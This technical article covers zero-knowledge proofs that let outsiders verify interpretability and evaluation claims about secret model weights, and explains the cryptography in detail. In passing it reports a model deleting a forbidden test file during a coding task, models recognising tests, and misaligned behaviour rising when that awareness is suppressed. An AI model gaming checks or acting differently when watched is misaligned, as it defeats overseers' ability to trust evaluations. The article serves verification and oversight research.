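# Zero-Knowledge Proofs and Verifiable Computation as Substitutes for Trusted Interpretability Auditors

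## Claims about a model's internals and what a zero-knowledge proof adds

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic procedure by which one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It belongs to the wider field of verifiable computation, in which whoever runs a program supplies the result along with quick-to-check evidence that the program ran as specified. Cryptographers have worked on zero-knowledge proofs since the 1980s, but their application to neural networks is recent. They are attractive for this use because the network itself can stay secret.

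Interpretability research tries to work out what a model's internal numbers represent. Some of its findings bear directly on safety, such as whether a model represents that it is being tested or that it is deceiving someone. The developers of the most capable models publish such findings but not the models themselves, so to rely on a finding, readers must trust the developer or an auditor the developer has let in. In principle, a developer could instead use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a stated measurement on its secret model gave the reported result. How much of this trust the proof could replace depends on what is measured and what the proof covers.

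### What developers measure

A large language model is a long calculation defined by its architecture (the layout of the calculation) and its weights, which are billions of numbers fixed by training. The model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes a long list of numbers and revises it layer by layer. These intermediate numbers are called activations, and the model computes new ones for each prompt using the same weights.

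A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that detects a property from a model's activations. A linear probe fires when the dot product $v \cdot a$ of a fixed direction $v$ and the activation vector $a$ exceeds a threshold. One way to find $v$ is to compare activations on two contrasting prompts. Anthropic did this in the June 2026 system card (the test report that accompanies a model) for Claude Mythos 5, to measure evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. For one probe, the company recorded the activations at the end of a prompt that described the Assistant as "undergoing testing" and at the end of a near-identical prompt about an ordinary conversation, then took the difference. To score a transcript, it sampled 300 tokens from the model's own turns, kept the highest reading on each of three such probes, rescaled each reading against transcripts of real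 use inside the company, and averaged the results. Other defensible choices at any of these steps would have given different numbers.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a trained dictionary that represents an activation vector as a sum of a few active features out of many. Researchers work out what each feature tracks after training. In April 2026, Anthropic used one on Claude Mythos Preview and found a feature related to self-aware rule breaking that was active while the model deleted a test file in a coding task that forbade changes to test files. It found no feature for awareness of a grader, although another interpretability tool suggested such awareness on about a tenth of the tokens. Anthropic suspected that the problem lay in its SAEs, which may have been too small to learn the feature. The lack of an active feature may therefore reflect the SAE's limits rather than what the model represents.

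Probes and SAEs find correlations. To test for causes, researchers change the model's activations and observe how its behaviour changes. Steering adds a multiple of a direction $v$ to the activations $a$, giving $a + \alpha v$, with a negative $\alpha$ to suppress the direction. Ablation removes the direction, giving $a - (v \cdot a)v$ when $v$ has length one. According to *Tim Hua's shortform*, a set of online research notes, Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 along SAE features and contrast directions. The model then mentioned less often that it might be in a test, and sometimes gave more misaligned responses.

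Anthropic suppressed each of three evaluation-awareness directions in Mythos 5 on 200 scenarios, weighted towards those in which the model tended to voice suspicion. Misaligned behaviour rose modestly, but only one of the three directions had a clear effect. As a control, the company also suppressed five directions built from irrelevant contrasts, such as a train arriving versus a train leaving. These shifted misaligned behaviour by comparable or smaller amounts, so it is hard to say how much of the rise came from the meaning of the evaluation-awareness directions and how much from simply disturbing the model.

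An invented example, loosely modelled on these experiments, will serve from here on. A developer of a closed model announces two results:

- On 3,000 test prompts, a linear deception probe at one layer fires on 1% of responses.
- Suppressing the direction for "this is a test" raises the rate of harmful actions by less than 2 percentage points.

Both claims are meant to reassure. If they hold up, the model rarely represents its own answers as deceptive, and its good behavior in tests depends little on whether it represents the situation as a possible test.

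### Why outsiders have to take the numbers on trust

Customers reach a closed model through an interface that accepts and returns text, so with enough money they can at least rerun a behavioural test. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, point out that such audits are expensive, and impossible for models with no public interface, such as those that screen job applicants. Outsiders cannot check interpretability claims this way at any budget, because the activations never leave the developer's machines and an outsider can neither apply the probe nor suppress a direction. A dishonest developer can also make up the outputs or the summary statistic, as South and colleagues observe.

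That leaves three options at present, and the default is to believe the developer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 states that the company ran most of the evaluations in-house and used outside testers for some. The readings of the model's activations came from the company's own pipeline. The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which combines the evidence into an argument about catastrophic risk, is redacted.

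Another option is to trust an auditor with privileged access. The evaluation group METR had roughly this role when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report and saw examples that were left out of the public version. In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) doubt that this arrangement can be used widely. The auditor must see trade secrets, have rare expertise and protect what it sees, and they argue that in many cases no candidate exists whom both sides trust. Even with better auditors, everyone else would still have to rely on the auditor's word.

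The remaining option is to obtain the weights. Anyone who has them, along with the test materials and the hardware to run the model, can repeat the measurement and vary it. But the developer then gives up the asset it was protecting, and some people also object, on safety grounds, to releasing the weights of the largest models.

Multi-party computation is a cryptographic alternative to zero-knowledge proofs in which several parties compute a result jointly while each keeps its own input hidden. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues reject it for audits because the more efficient versions assume that everyone follows the rules, which an auditor cannot assume. They estimate that auditing the training of a small eight-layer image network with a version that withstands cheating could take up to 5 petabytes of communication.

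### Commitments and proofs

Before a developer can prove anything about secret weights, it has to fix which weights the proof is about, and it does this with a commitment. A commitment takes data $m$ and a random number $\rho$ and returns a short fingerprint, $\mathrm{Commit}(m; \rho)$. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, require it to be binding, so that nobody can feasibly open one fingerprint to two different sets of data, and hiding, so that the fingerprint leaks nothing about the data. Hiding requires the random number because, without it, anyone who guessed the data could recompute the fingerprint and confirm the guess.

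A cryptographic commitment is much like a sealed envelope left on a table. The writer cannot change the note inside, and nobody else can read it. Others would normally have to open the envelope to learn anything about the note, but a zero-knowledge proof lets the writer prove a claim about it while the envelope stays sealed.

The prover, here the developer, makes the proof. The verifier checks it, and could be a regulator, a customer or a rival. Both know the statement, which is the public claim. Only the prover knows the witness, the secret data that make the claim true; here the witness is mainly the weights. A fixed rule, the relation $\mathcal{R}$, takes a statement $x$ and a witness $w$ and returns yes or no. To prove $x$ is to convince the verifier that one holds a $w$ for which the rule returns yes. Three properties make this worth something:

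- Completeness: if the statement is true and both sides follow the procedure, the verifier accepts.
- Soundness: a prover cannot get a false statement accepted, except with negligible probability.
- Zero knowledge: the verifier learns nothing from the exchange beyond the truth of the statement.

For audits, Luck and colleagues ask for knowledge soundness, a stronger form of soundness in which the prover must actually possess a valid witness if the verifier accepts. The whole scheme depends on this requirement. A fingerprint is much shorter than a model, so many other files share it, even though nobody can find one. The claim that *some* weights exist which match the fingerprint and pass the test could therefore be true of almost any fingerprint, including that of a model that fails. Knowledge soundness means that the developer has such weights, and binding means that it cannot have a second,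 different set with the same fingerprint.

A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement it proves, but that statement is as public as the developer makes it. In the system of Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, the statement reveals the model's architecture, and South and colleagues concede that theirs leaks the general type of model. An academic group may not mind this, but a company that treats its architecture as a trade secret would.

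Many proof systems for neural networks produce zkSNARKs, or "zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive arguments of knowledge". Succinct means that the proof is short. Non-interactive means that the prover issues the proof once and anyone can check it later without the prover's help, whereas an interactive proof may convince only the verifier who took part. An argument is slightly weaker than a proof in the strict sense, because it is sound only against provers with realistic amounts of computing power. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues give a general description, in which a zkSNARK shows that the prover computed some function $F(x, w)$ correctly, where $x$ is public and $w$ is private. The prover must first rewrite the model's calculation as equations that a proof system can handle, and this step accounts for most of the difficulty.

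### The example as a provable statement

Proof systems need a predicate, a precisely specified yes-or-no test. Luck and colleagues give accuracy as a simple case: the test returns yes if the model's error rate on a given dataset is at or below a public threshold. The developer's two announcements need the same treatment. Write $a_i$ for the activations at the chosen layer, averaged over the tokens of response $i$, and $\tau$ for the probe's threshold. One percent of 3,000 is 30, so the first predicate is

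$$\#\{\, i : v \cdot a_i > \tau \,\} = 30.$$

For the second, let $h$ be the number of responses with a harmful action when the model runs normally and $h'$ the number when the developer suppresses the test direction. If both runs use the same 3,000 prompts, a rise of less than 2 percentage points means

$$h' - h < 60.$$

The full statement is that the developer knows weights $W$ and a random number $\rho$ such that $\mathrm{Commit}(W; \rho)$ equals the published fingerprint, and that both predicates hold when the model runs with $W$. One possible division between public and secret information is:

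| Part of the claim | Public | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Architecture, fingerprint of the weights | Weights, random number in the commitment |
| Test | The 3,000 prompts, the random seeds for generating text, the rule for counting an action as harmful | The responses, unless the developer shows them |
| Directions | Layer, threshold, strength of suppression, fingerprints of both directions | The directions themselves, if the developer prefers |
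| Result | 30 responses flagged, a rise of less than 2 points | All activations, and which 30 responses the probe flagged |

The developer could publish the deception direction, but this might help someone design a model or a prompt that evades the probe. If the developer keeps it secret, the statement so far doesn't rule out a badly chosen direction that would make the probe hardly ever fire. If another AI model applies the rule for harmful actions to hidden responses, the proof must also cover that model's calculation.

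### Three questions

Even if the developer publishes this proof and it checks out, a reader still has to ask whether the developer ran the computation correctly, whether it ran on the model that people use, and whether the result means what the developer says.

A zero-knowledge proof gives its strongest assurance about whether the computation was done correctly. If the cryptography and software are sound, 30 is the count for the committed weights, and the reader can accept that count without trusting anyone's honesty.

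The fingerprint alone does not show that the service customers pay for uses those weights. South and colleagues note that backing up a scientific result only requires showing that a model with the stated performance exists. To reassure a customer, the provider must also show that this model produced the customer's answers, for instance by proving individual answers against the same fingerprint. Providers can have commercial reasons to substitute something else. *NanoZK* (2026), which presents a proof system for language models, lists cheaper models, silent reductions in numerical precision and cached replies as examples. Mismatches can also be disclosed openly. Anthropic states that the activations in its white-box analysis of Mythos 5.1 came from an early snapshot of the model, and that the safeguards on Fable 5.1 can hand a conversation over to a less capable model. Someone therefore has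 to define "the model in use" before anyone can prove a claim about it.

A zero-knowledge proof doesn't establish what a result means. Anthropic measured evaluation awareness in Mythos 5 with probes, with a tool that describes activations in words, and by asking the model afterwards. All three methods could distinguish tests from real use, but their results correlated only weakly with one another. One of the probe directions may also track how friendly and conversational the model is. A valid proof that such a probe fired on a given share of responses could still leave open what the probe detects.

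The same gap appears in a dispute over a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2. Its system card gives 43% of audit transcripts an evaluation-awareness score of 6 or more out of 10, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. A score of 6 means that the internal readings connect the awareness to a concrete choice by the model. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, an outside critic, cheema (2026), finds the wording of the result confusing and objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how far the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A proof that the company's pipeline produced the 43% figure would not answer that objection, because it concerns a quantity that the card does not report.

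## How a neural network's computation is turned into a proof

Both of the developer's announcements depend on running the model, so a proof mostly has to cover ordinary inference, the calculation of an output from an input. In *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) write the basic statement as $f_\theta(x) - \hat{y} = 0$, which means that the model $f$ with weights $\theta$ returns exactly $\hat{y}$ for the input $x$.

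A verifier without the weights cannot rerun the model. But checking an answer can take far less work than finding it, and a single random check can reveal an error anywhere in a large table of numbers. Nearly everything below relies on this.

### A random check of a matrix product

Most of the arithmetic in a language model multiplies a matrix of activations by a matrix of weights. Suppose for the moment that the verifier has both matrices:

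$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\qquad AB=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}.$$

The prover supplies a matrix $C$ and claims that it equals $AB$. The verifier picks a vector $r$ and compares $A(Br)$ with $Cr$, which avoids multiplying $A$ by $B$. With $r=(1,10)$, $Br$ is $(65,87)$ and $A(Br)$ is $(239,543)$. With the correct $C$, $Cr$ is also $(239,543)$. If the prover had written 51 for the last entry of $C$, $Cr$ would be $(239,553)$, which doesn't match. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, computing $AB$ by the textbook method takes about 69 billion multiplications, and this check takes about 50 million.

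The prover must not know $r$ in advance. A prover who knew $r$ would be $(1,10)$ could replace the bottom row $(43,50)$ with $(53,49)$, since $53+490$ is also 543. The verifier therefore draws each entry of $r$ at random from $p$ possible values after receiving $C$. If $d$ is the difference between a wrong row and the true one, the wrong row passes only if $d\cdot r=0$. At least one entry of $d$ is not zero, and whatever the other entries of $r$ are, only one value of the entry that multiplies it makes the sum zero. So a wrong product passes with probability at most $1/p$.

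This argument needs a set of $p$ numbers in which addition, subtraction, multiplication and division all work exactly. The integers from 0 to $p-1$ form such a set, called a finite field, if $p$ is prime and we keep only the remainder after dividing by $p$. Modulo 101, for instance, $60+50$ is 9, and one half is 51 because $2\cdot 51=102$ leaves a remainder of 1. In proof systems built on elliptic curves, the numbers are about 256 bits long (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*), so $1/p$ is negligible.

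### Weights, integers and a record of the run

In practice, the verifier has neither matrix, because the activations in $A$ and the weights in $B$ are secret. The prover has to commit to both matrices before the verifier sends any random challenges.

The prover starts by committing to the weights once, and it reuses that commitment for every later proof. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach for models like GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019.

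Language models compute with floating-point numbers, a computer's version of scientific notation, but a finite field contains only whole numbers. The prover's next step is therefore to replace each real number $x$ with an integer $q$ such that $x \approx S(q-z)$. The scale $S$ sets the spacing between the values that can be represented, and the offset $z$ allows $q$ to represent negative numbers. Qu and colleagues use integers from 0 to 65,535.

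If $S=0.01$ and $z=0$, then 0.52 becomes 52 and 1.23 becomes 123. Their product, 6,396, is in units of 0.0001, so the prover divides by 100 to return to units of 0.01 and rounds 63.96 to 64. Without this rescaling, the numbers would grow from layer to layer until they passed $p$ and wrapped around.

Rounding is awkward to prove, because it is neither an addition nor a multiplication. In zkGPT, the prover simply supplies the rounded answer and shows that it lies in the right range. For 64, the test is

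$$100\,(2\cdot 64-1)\;\le\; 2\cdot 6396\;<\;100\,(2\cdot 64+1),$$

or $12{,}700\le 12{,}792<12{,}900$. The answer 65 would fail. Square roots, which models need when they normalise activations, work the same way: 7 is the rounded root of 50 because $13^2\le 4\cdot 50<15^2$. Computing a root takes a series of steps, whereas checking one takes two comparisons.

The integer model differs slightly from the original. Qu and colleagues found that the conversion raised GPT-2's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 29.3 to 29.5, from 41.3 to 41.7 and from 48.4 to 48.7 on three standard text collections. The loss in text quality is small, but perplexity does not directly measure how far a probe's readings move. In the running example, a response that scores just below the deception probe's threshold in the original model could score just above it in the integer version. Because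 the proof would cover the integer version, the developer would have to serve that version to customers or show separately that the two agree closely enough.

The prover then runs the integer model and records every intermediate value, including all activations and rounded results. This record and the weights together form the witness. The prover must also commit to the record, with a new commitment for each input.

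Keeping the record takes memory, but it lets the prover treat each step as a separate small claim. The prover can show that layer 7's recorded output follows from its recorded input without first showing the same for layer 6. Qu and colleagues therefore arrange the checks for different parts of the network side by side, so that many processor threads can work on them at once. The record also contains the activations that a probe reads.

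### Sumcheck: one number in place of a matrix

The verifier now holds only commitments to $A$, $B$ and $C$, so it can't compute $Br$, which requires all of $B$. But the prover can prove that a few values computed from the matrices are correct without revealing the matrices. The sumcheck protocol, which dates from around 1990, reduces a claim about a very long sum to a claim about a few such values.

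It works on polynomials, so the prover first has to turn lists of numbers into polynomials. Give the four entries of $a=(1,2,3,4)$ the binary labels 00, 01, 10 and 11. Exactly one polynomial returns these entries at their labels and has degree at most one in each variable:

$$\tilde a(x_1,x_2)=1+2x_1+x_2.$$

Mathematicians call this polynomial the multilinear extension of the list. It also has values at points that are not labels, such as $\tilde a(3,2)=9$. Two different lists produce polynomials that disagree at almost every point of a large field, so changing an entry almost certainly changes the value at a random point, just as it would change $Cr$ in the matrix check.

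A matrix gets an extension with one group of variables for the row and another for the column. Sun, Li and Zhang (2024), in *zkLLM*, an early proof system built for large language models, state the product $C=AB$ in this form:

$$\tilde C(u,v)=\sum_{i\in\{0,1\}^k}\tilde A(u,i)\,\tilde B(i,v).$$

Here $2^k$ is the number of columns of $A$, and $u$ and $v$ are random points that the verifier chooses. The left side is one value of the committed matrix $C$. The right side is a sum of $2^k$ terms, none of which the verifier can compute.

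In general, the prover claims that $H$ is the sum of $g(x_1,\dots,x_n)$ over all ways of setting each variable to 0 or 1. The protocol takes one round per variable.

1. The prover sends a polynomial $g_1(X)$, which should equal the sum with $x_1$ left open as $X$ and all other variables summed over 0 and 1. The verifier checks that its degree is not too high and that $g_1(0)+g_1(1)=H$.
2. The verifier draws a random $r_1$ and sends it to the prover. The prover now has to justify the value $g_1(r_1)$, which is again a sum, with one variable fewer.
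3. They repeat this for the remaining variables. At the end, only the single value $g(r_1,\dots,r_n)$ is left to check.

A small case shows the mechanism. The prover has secret activations $a=(1,2,3,4)$ and secret weights $w=(1,3,2,4)$, and claims that their dot product is 29. A matrix product consists of many such dot products, and a linear probe computes one as well. The extension of $w$ is $1+x_1+2x_2$, so

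$$g(x_1,x_2)=(1+2x_1+x_2)(1+x_1+2x_2).$$

All arithmetic is modulo 101, although the numbers here stay small enough that no wrapping occurs.

- In round one, the prover sends $g_1(X)=7+11X+4X^2$. The verifier finds $g_1(0)+g_1(1)=7+22=29$, as it should be, and draws $r_1=3$. The value to justify is now $g_1(3)=76$.
- In round two, the prover sends $g_2(X)=g(3,X)=28+18X+2X^2$. The verifier finds $28+48=76$ and draws $r_2=2$, which gives $g_2(2)=72$.
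- To finish, the prover uses the commitments to show that $\tilde a(3,2)=9$ and $\tilde w(3,2)=8$. Their product is 72, and the verifier accepts.

Suppose the prover instead claims 30. It can't send the true $g_1$, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 29, so it sends another polynomial, such as $7+12X+4X^2$. At $r_1=3$ this gives 79, where the true polynomial gives 76, so the values of the next polynomial at 0 and 1 must add up to 79. The prover can send $28+21X+2X^2$, which passes this test because $28+51=79$. At $r_2=2$ this gives 78, but the $a$ and $w$ that the prover committed to at the start give 72, so the verifier rejects.

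A cheating prover goes undetected only if a random draw hits a point where its false polynomial agrees with the true one. Two different polynomials of degree $d$ agree on at most $d$ points. The chance that a false claim survives all rounds, called the soundness error, is therefore at most the sum of the degrees in each variable divided by the size of the field (Katz, *ZK Proofs*). In the toy case that is $4/101$, or about 4%. For a matrix product with an inner dimension of 4,096, there are 12 rounds of degree 2, and in a 254-bit field the bound is around $10^{-75}$. Qu and colleagues put the security of the elliptic curve they use at only about 100 bits, so an attacker would do far better to attack the cryptography than to rely on chance.

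The messages in this exchange leak information. From $g_1(0)=7$, the verifier learns the dot product of the first halves of $a$ and $w$. To make the protocol zero-knowledge, the prover has to add random masking polynomials that hide such partial sums but still let the checks pass. Qu and colleagues mention that masking can be added to zkGPT. The confidentiality of the weights depends on it, so a developer would have to make sure its own software includes it.

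Sumcheck requires little computation from the prover by the standards of cryptography. According to Sun and colleagues, the work of proving the product of an $m\times n$ and an $n\times p$ matrix grows with $mn+np$, while the multiplication itself grows with $mnp$. Sumcheck also suits layered networks, because the prover can chain the checks. zkLLM starts at the output and reduces a claim about each layer's result to a claim about its input and weights, continuing back to the prompt. *NanoZK* instead proves each layer separately and uses commitments to the activations that pass between layers.

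### Lookup tables for GELU and softmax

Between the matrix products, a network applies functions that do not reduce neatly to additions and multiplications. GELU is one of them. It multiplies a number by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below it, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero. After the conversion to integers, however, only finitely many inputs are possible, so both sides can agree on a table of all the answers. Here is a toy table with inputs in steps of 0.5 and outputs in steps of 0.1:

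| Input integer | Real input | GELU | Output integer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1.0 | −0.159 | −2 |
| −1 | −0.5 | −0.154 | −2 |
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.000 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.346 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.841 | 8 |

The prover then has to show that every input-output pair in its secret record appears in the public table. This kind of proof is called a lookup argument.

Suppose the record contains the pairs (1, 3), (1, 3) and (2, 8). The prover commits to them, and the verifier draws a random number, say 10, for merging each pair into one number: the input plus 10 times the output. The record becomes 31, 31, 82, and the table becomes −22, −21, 0, 31, 82. The prover also commits to how often it used each row, here 0, 0, 0, 2, 1. zkLLM relies on the fact that all entries of the record lie in the table exactly when suitable counts make two sums of fractions agree for every $\beta$:

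$$\frac{1}{\beta+31}+\frac{1}{\beta+31}+\frac{1}{\beta+82}=\frac{2}{\beta+31}+\frac{1}{\beta+82}.$$

If the prover had included the false pair (1, 4), the left side would contain $1/(\beta+41)$, which no choice of counts could produce on the right. The verifier tests the equation at one random $\beta$, and the prover uses sumcheck to prove the two sums, which in practice have many terms.

Tables used in practice are finer. *NanoZK* uses 65,536 entries per function and reports an average relative error of 0.026% for GELU and a perplexity change of less than 0.0001.

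Softmax is harder because each output depends on all the inputs. In the attention part of a model, each token assigns scores $z_1,\dots,z_n$ to itself and the tokens before it, and softmax turns these scores into positive weights $e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$ that add up to one. A table of every possible row of scores would be far too large. Qu and colleagues count $2^{512}$ possible inputs for just 32 scores of 16 bits each.

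Sun and colleagues get around this by subtracting a number $\hat z$ from every score in the row, chosen so that the exponentials $e^{z_i-\hat z}$ already add up to one. Computing $\hat z$ takes a logarithm of a sum of exponentials, which would be hard to prove, but the prover only has to show that the resulting weights add up to one, within a tolerance for rounding. Because a larger $\hat z$ always makes the sum smaller, essentially only one value can pass this check.

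For scores of 1 and 0, $\hat z=1.31$ gives weights of 0.733 and 0.270, which add up to 1 within rounding error. With $\hat z=2$, the weights would add up to only 0.50.

For the exponentials themselves, zkLLM splits each exponent into digits, because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials:

$$e^{-1.31}=e^{-1}\cdot e^{-0.3}\cdot e^{-0.01}\approx 0.368\cdot 0.741\cdot 0.990\approx 0.270.$$

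Three tables of ten entries do the work of one table with a thousand.

zkGPT handles softmax differently. The prover subtracts the largest score in the row, looks up each exponential in a single table, and proves the final division with a range check like the one for rounding. Range checks are the bottleneck in this design, so Qu and colleagues merge neighbouring steps wherever one rounding can replace two. This removes nearly 30% of the roundings in attention and nearly half of those in GELU and in normalisation. It never moves a result further from the exact value, and it often brings it closer.

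### Opening the commitments at random points

Each of these checks ends with the prover having to show that the extension of a committed list has a certain value at a random point, as with $\tilde w(3,2)=8$ above. Opening an ordinary commitment would reveal the whole list, so proof systems use polynomial commitments, which let the prover prove the value at one point without opening the list.

zkGPT uses a scheme called Hyrax, which arranges $N$ numbers in a square grid and makes one commitment for each row. These commitments add up just as the rows do. The verifier can therefore combine them into a commitment to a weighted sum of all the rows, and the prover has to answer only for that one combined row. The size of the proof and the verifier's effort both grow with $\sqrt N$, which is about 32,000 for a billion weights.

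KZG, another widely used scheme, compresses the whole polynomial into a single point on an elliptic curve and has very short openings. But someone must generate its public parameters from a secret number and then destroy that number, since anyone who kept it could forge openings. Hyrax and the scheme in *NanoZK* need no such secret, and the *NanoZK* scheme's proofs grow only with the logarithm of the size of the computation. A third family avoids elliptic curves by applying an error-correcting code to the data and hashing the result.

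Xia and colleagues point out that the interactive part of a proof and the commitment scheme can be chosen largely independently, so a developer could keep the same sumchecks and lookups and change the commitment scheme.

Openings also tie the proof to the published commitment to the weights. Without them, the prover could run every sumcheck honestly on a different, better-behaved set of weights. The prover publishes the commitment before it learns the random points at which it must evaluate $\tilde W$, the extension of the weights, so it cannot tailor the commitment to those points.

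### Replacing the verifier's questions with a hash

In the protocol described so far, the verifier draws a new random number in every round. The Fiat–Shamir technique makes the proof non-interactive by computing these numbers from the prover's messages.

The Fiat–Shamir transform relies on a hash function, which turns any data into a fixed-length number that nobody can predict without doing the calculation. In the toy sumcheck, the prover would compute $r_1$ by hashing the statement, the commitments, the claimed total of 29 and the polynomial $7+11X+4X^2$. For $r_2$, it would hash all of that plus the second polynomial. The prover then publishes its messages as one file, and anyone can recompute the hashes and repeat the checks.

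A prover who wants a more favorable challenge $r_1$ has to change a message, but can't predict what the new $r_1$ will be. The hash must cover the statement and every earlier message, because otherwise the prover could see the challenge and then change whatever the hash left out.

Fiat–Shamir lets a cheating prover try one false message after another in private and publish only one that happens to pass. In a live exchange, the verifier would catch the prover after a wrong guess. With the toy field and its 4% error, a few dozen attempts might be enough. Real systems use such large fields partly to make the error so small that no feasible number of attempts helps.

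Some interactive systems cannot make this switch. Qu and colleagues compare zkGPT, whose proof is 101 kilobytes, with one such system that exchanges 2.24 gigabytes of data to prove a single run of GPT-2. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025), which adapts the DeepSeek language model, combines Fiat–Shamir with proofs that verify other proofs, and its final proof is the same size regardless of the computation's length.

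### One forward pass or a whole text

A forward pass is one run of the network over a piece of text, and it produces a score for every possible next token. To write a response, the model runs a forward pass, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. A proof of one forward pass therefore covers only one step in writing a response, while the developer's example needs 3,000 complete responses.

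Proving each step separately would be wasteful because the prover would repeat much of its work. For a text of 512 tokens, it would process one token, then two, then three, and so on up to 512, for a total of 131,328 token positions.

In these models, attention lets each token draw only on itself and the tokens before it, a restriction called the causal mask. Later tokens therefore don't change the activations at earlier positions, so the prover can run the finished text through the network in a single pass and get the same scores the network produced while writing it. The prover then only has to show that each token is the one the selection rule picks from the scores before it. If the rule is to take the highest score, the prover shows that no other token scored higher. If the rule involves chance, the statement being proved must include the random seed.

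*VeriLLM* (2025) uses the same fact to check outputs by rerunning the model. A verifier who has the complete output can skip the slow token-by-token phase.

The single pass must reproduce the original numbers exactly, so later tokens must not change how the prover rounds the activations of earlier tokens to integers. That could happen if the scale $S$ depended on the largest activation in the text. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026), a system for proving the work of AI agents, avoids this by deriving the scales from the weights alone.

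Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *DeepProve*, also certify a finished output instead of reproducing the writing process inside the proof. By their account, the alternatives would make the number of equations grow with the square of the text's length or require a costly simulation of computer memory. DeepProve uses sumcheck and lookup arguments, much like its two predecessors, and differs from them mainly in what it covers:

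| System | What it proves | Models | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (Sun and colleagues, 2024) | One forward pass | Up to 13 billion weights | Hyrax-style |
| zkGPT (Qu and colleagues, 2025) | One forward pass | GPT-2 | Hyrax |
| DeepProve (Gailly and colleagues, 2026) | A whole generated text | GPT-2 and Gemma 3, a small Google model | HyperKZG, a variant of KZG |

Researchers disagree somewhat about how much the two older systems, zkLLM and zkGPT, prove. Sun and colleagues say zkLLM proves the entire inference process. Gailly and colleagues say it concentrates on components such as softmax, and they call zkGPT a partial implementation for a single token. The accounts probably differ partly because they count different steps as inference. According to Wang and colleagues, earlier systems prove only the network's main layers and leave out the steps before them, which turn tokens into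 lists of numbers, and the steps after them, which turn the final scores back into a token.

Those steps matter to an outside auditor. zkGPT treats the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent the input tokens) as public, but a model looks them up in a table that is part of its weights. A developer of a closed model who used zkGPT unchanged would reveal the table's row for every token in its test prompts, and an outsider without the table still could not tell whether those rows belonged to the published prompts or to easier ones. For a claim about 3,000 named prompts, the proof has to start from the tokens, as it does in zkAgent.

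## Proving test results for a model whose weights stay secret

A developer who can prove one output can prove the result of a whole test by repeating the proof for every item in the test set and adding up the results. In 2024, South and colleagues generalized this into a procedure they call verifiable evaluation. They intended it for accuracy and bias tests, which use a model's outputs, but the procedure changes little for tests based on activations.

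### A score with a proof attached

The developer first translates the model into equations and generates two keys. It uses the proving key, which can be hundreds of gigabytes, to make proofs. Everyone else uses the verification key, which is a few kilobytes, to check them. The developer then runs the model on a public test set in the ordinary way and saves the inputs and outputs.

For each test item, the developer proves that weights with a published hash produce the given output from the given input. Every proof carries the same hash, so a reader can see that the developer used the same model for the easy and hard questions.

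The simplest way to publish the result is to release the model's outputs with a proof for each one. Anyone can then calculate the overall score and other scores from the same data. If a company published a face-recognition test this way to show overall accuracy, a careful reader might find that the system does better on white and male faces. But a competitor could use the outputs to train a copy of the model. To prevent this, the developer can publish only the final score, with one more proof that the individual proofs are valid and that the scoring code was run on their outputs. Readers then can't calculate other scores, and someone has to inspect the scoring code, because the proof would be valid even if the code contained a mistake.

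A customer who doubts an answer can later challenge the developer to prove it against the same hash. The developer keeps a record of each run, which adds almost no overhead, and makes a proof only when someone asks for one. South and colleagues call this "predict, then prove". They admit that it weakens the guarantee slightly, since the proof shows that the committed model can produce the answer, but a different model may have produced it at the time.

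They tried the system on a range of small models:

| Model | Weights | Time to prove one run | Proving key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small general-purpose network | 3,600 | 0.3 seconds | 14 MB |
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 seconds | 390 MB |
| LSTM, an older kind of sequence model | 29,000 | 35 seconds | 4.1 GB |
| Image generator (one half of the network) | 1.1 million | 142 seconds | 16 GB |
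| nanoGPT, a tiny language model | 250,000 | 46 minutes | 219 GB |

Proving time depends on how many operations a model performs, which is why nanoGPT took about twenty times as long as an image generator with four times as many weights. For a language model, each proof covers a single token. At 46 minutes each, 3,000 one-token answers would take 97 days if the developer proved them one after another. The developer could prove them in parallel, because all the answers exist before the proving starts, but every machine would need enough memory for the proving key. South and colleagues found that the size of this key was the tightest limit, and they described their system as extremely slow and unsuited to frontier models. Checking a proof took under three seconds, even for nanoGPT.

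### Proving where the weights came from

Some questions about a model's training, such as whether a company used an illustrator's pictures, cannot be answered from test scores. ZkAudit, a system Waiwitlikhit and colleagues presented in 2024, therefore covers training as well.

The developer commits to every item of training data. Public randomness then sets the order of the items, so that the developer can't use the order to plant hidden behaviour on chosen inputs. In each of many training steps, the developer runs the model on some examples, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts the weights slightly. The developer proves that it carried out each step correctly, starting from random weights or a public model, and then publishes a commitment to the final weights.

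An outsider can now send the developer an audit function, which is any calculation on the training data and the weights. The developer runs it privately and publishes the result with a proof. The proof refers to the same commitments as before, so the result must be based on the data and weights from the training run.

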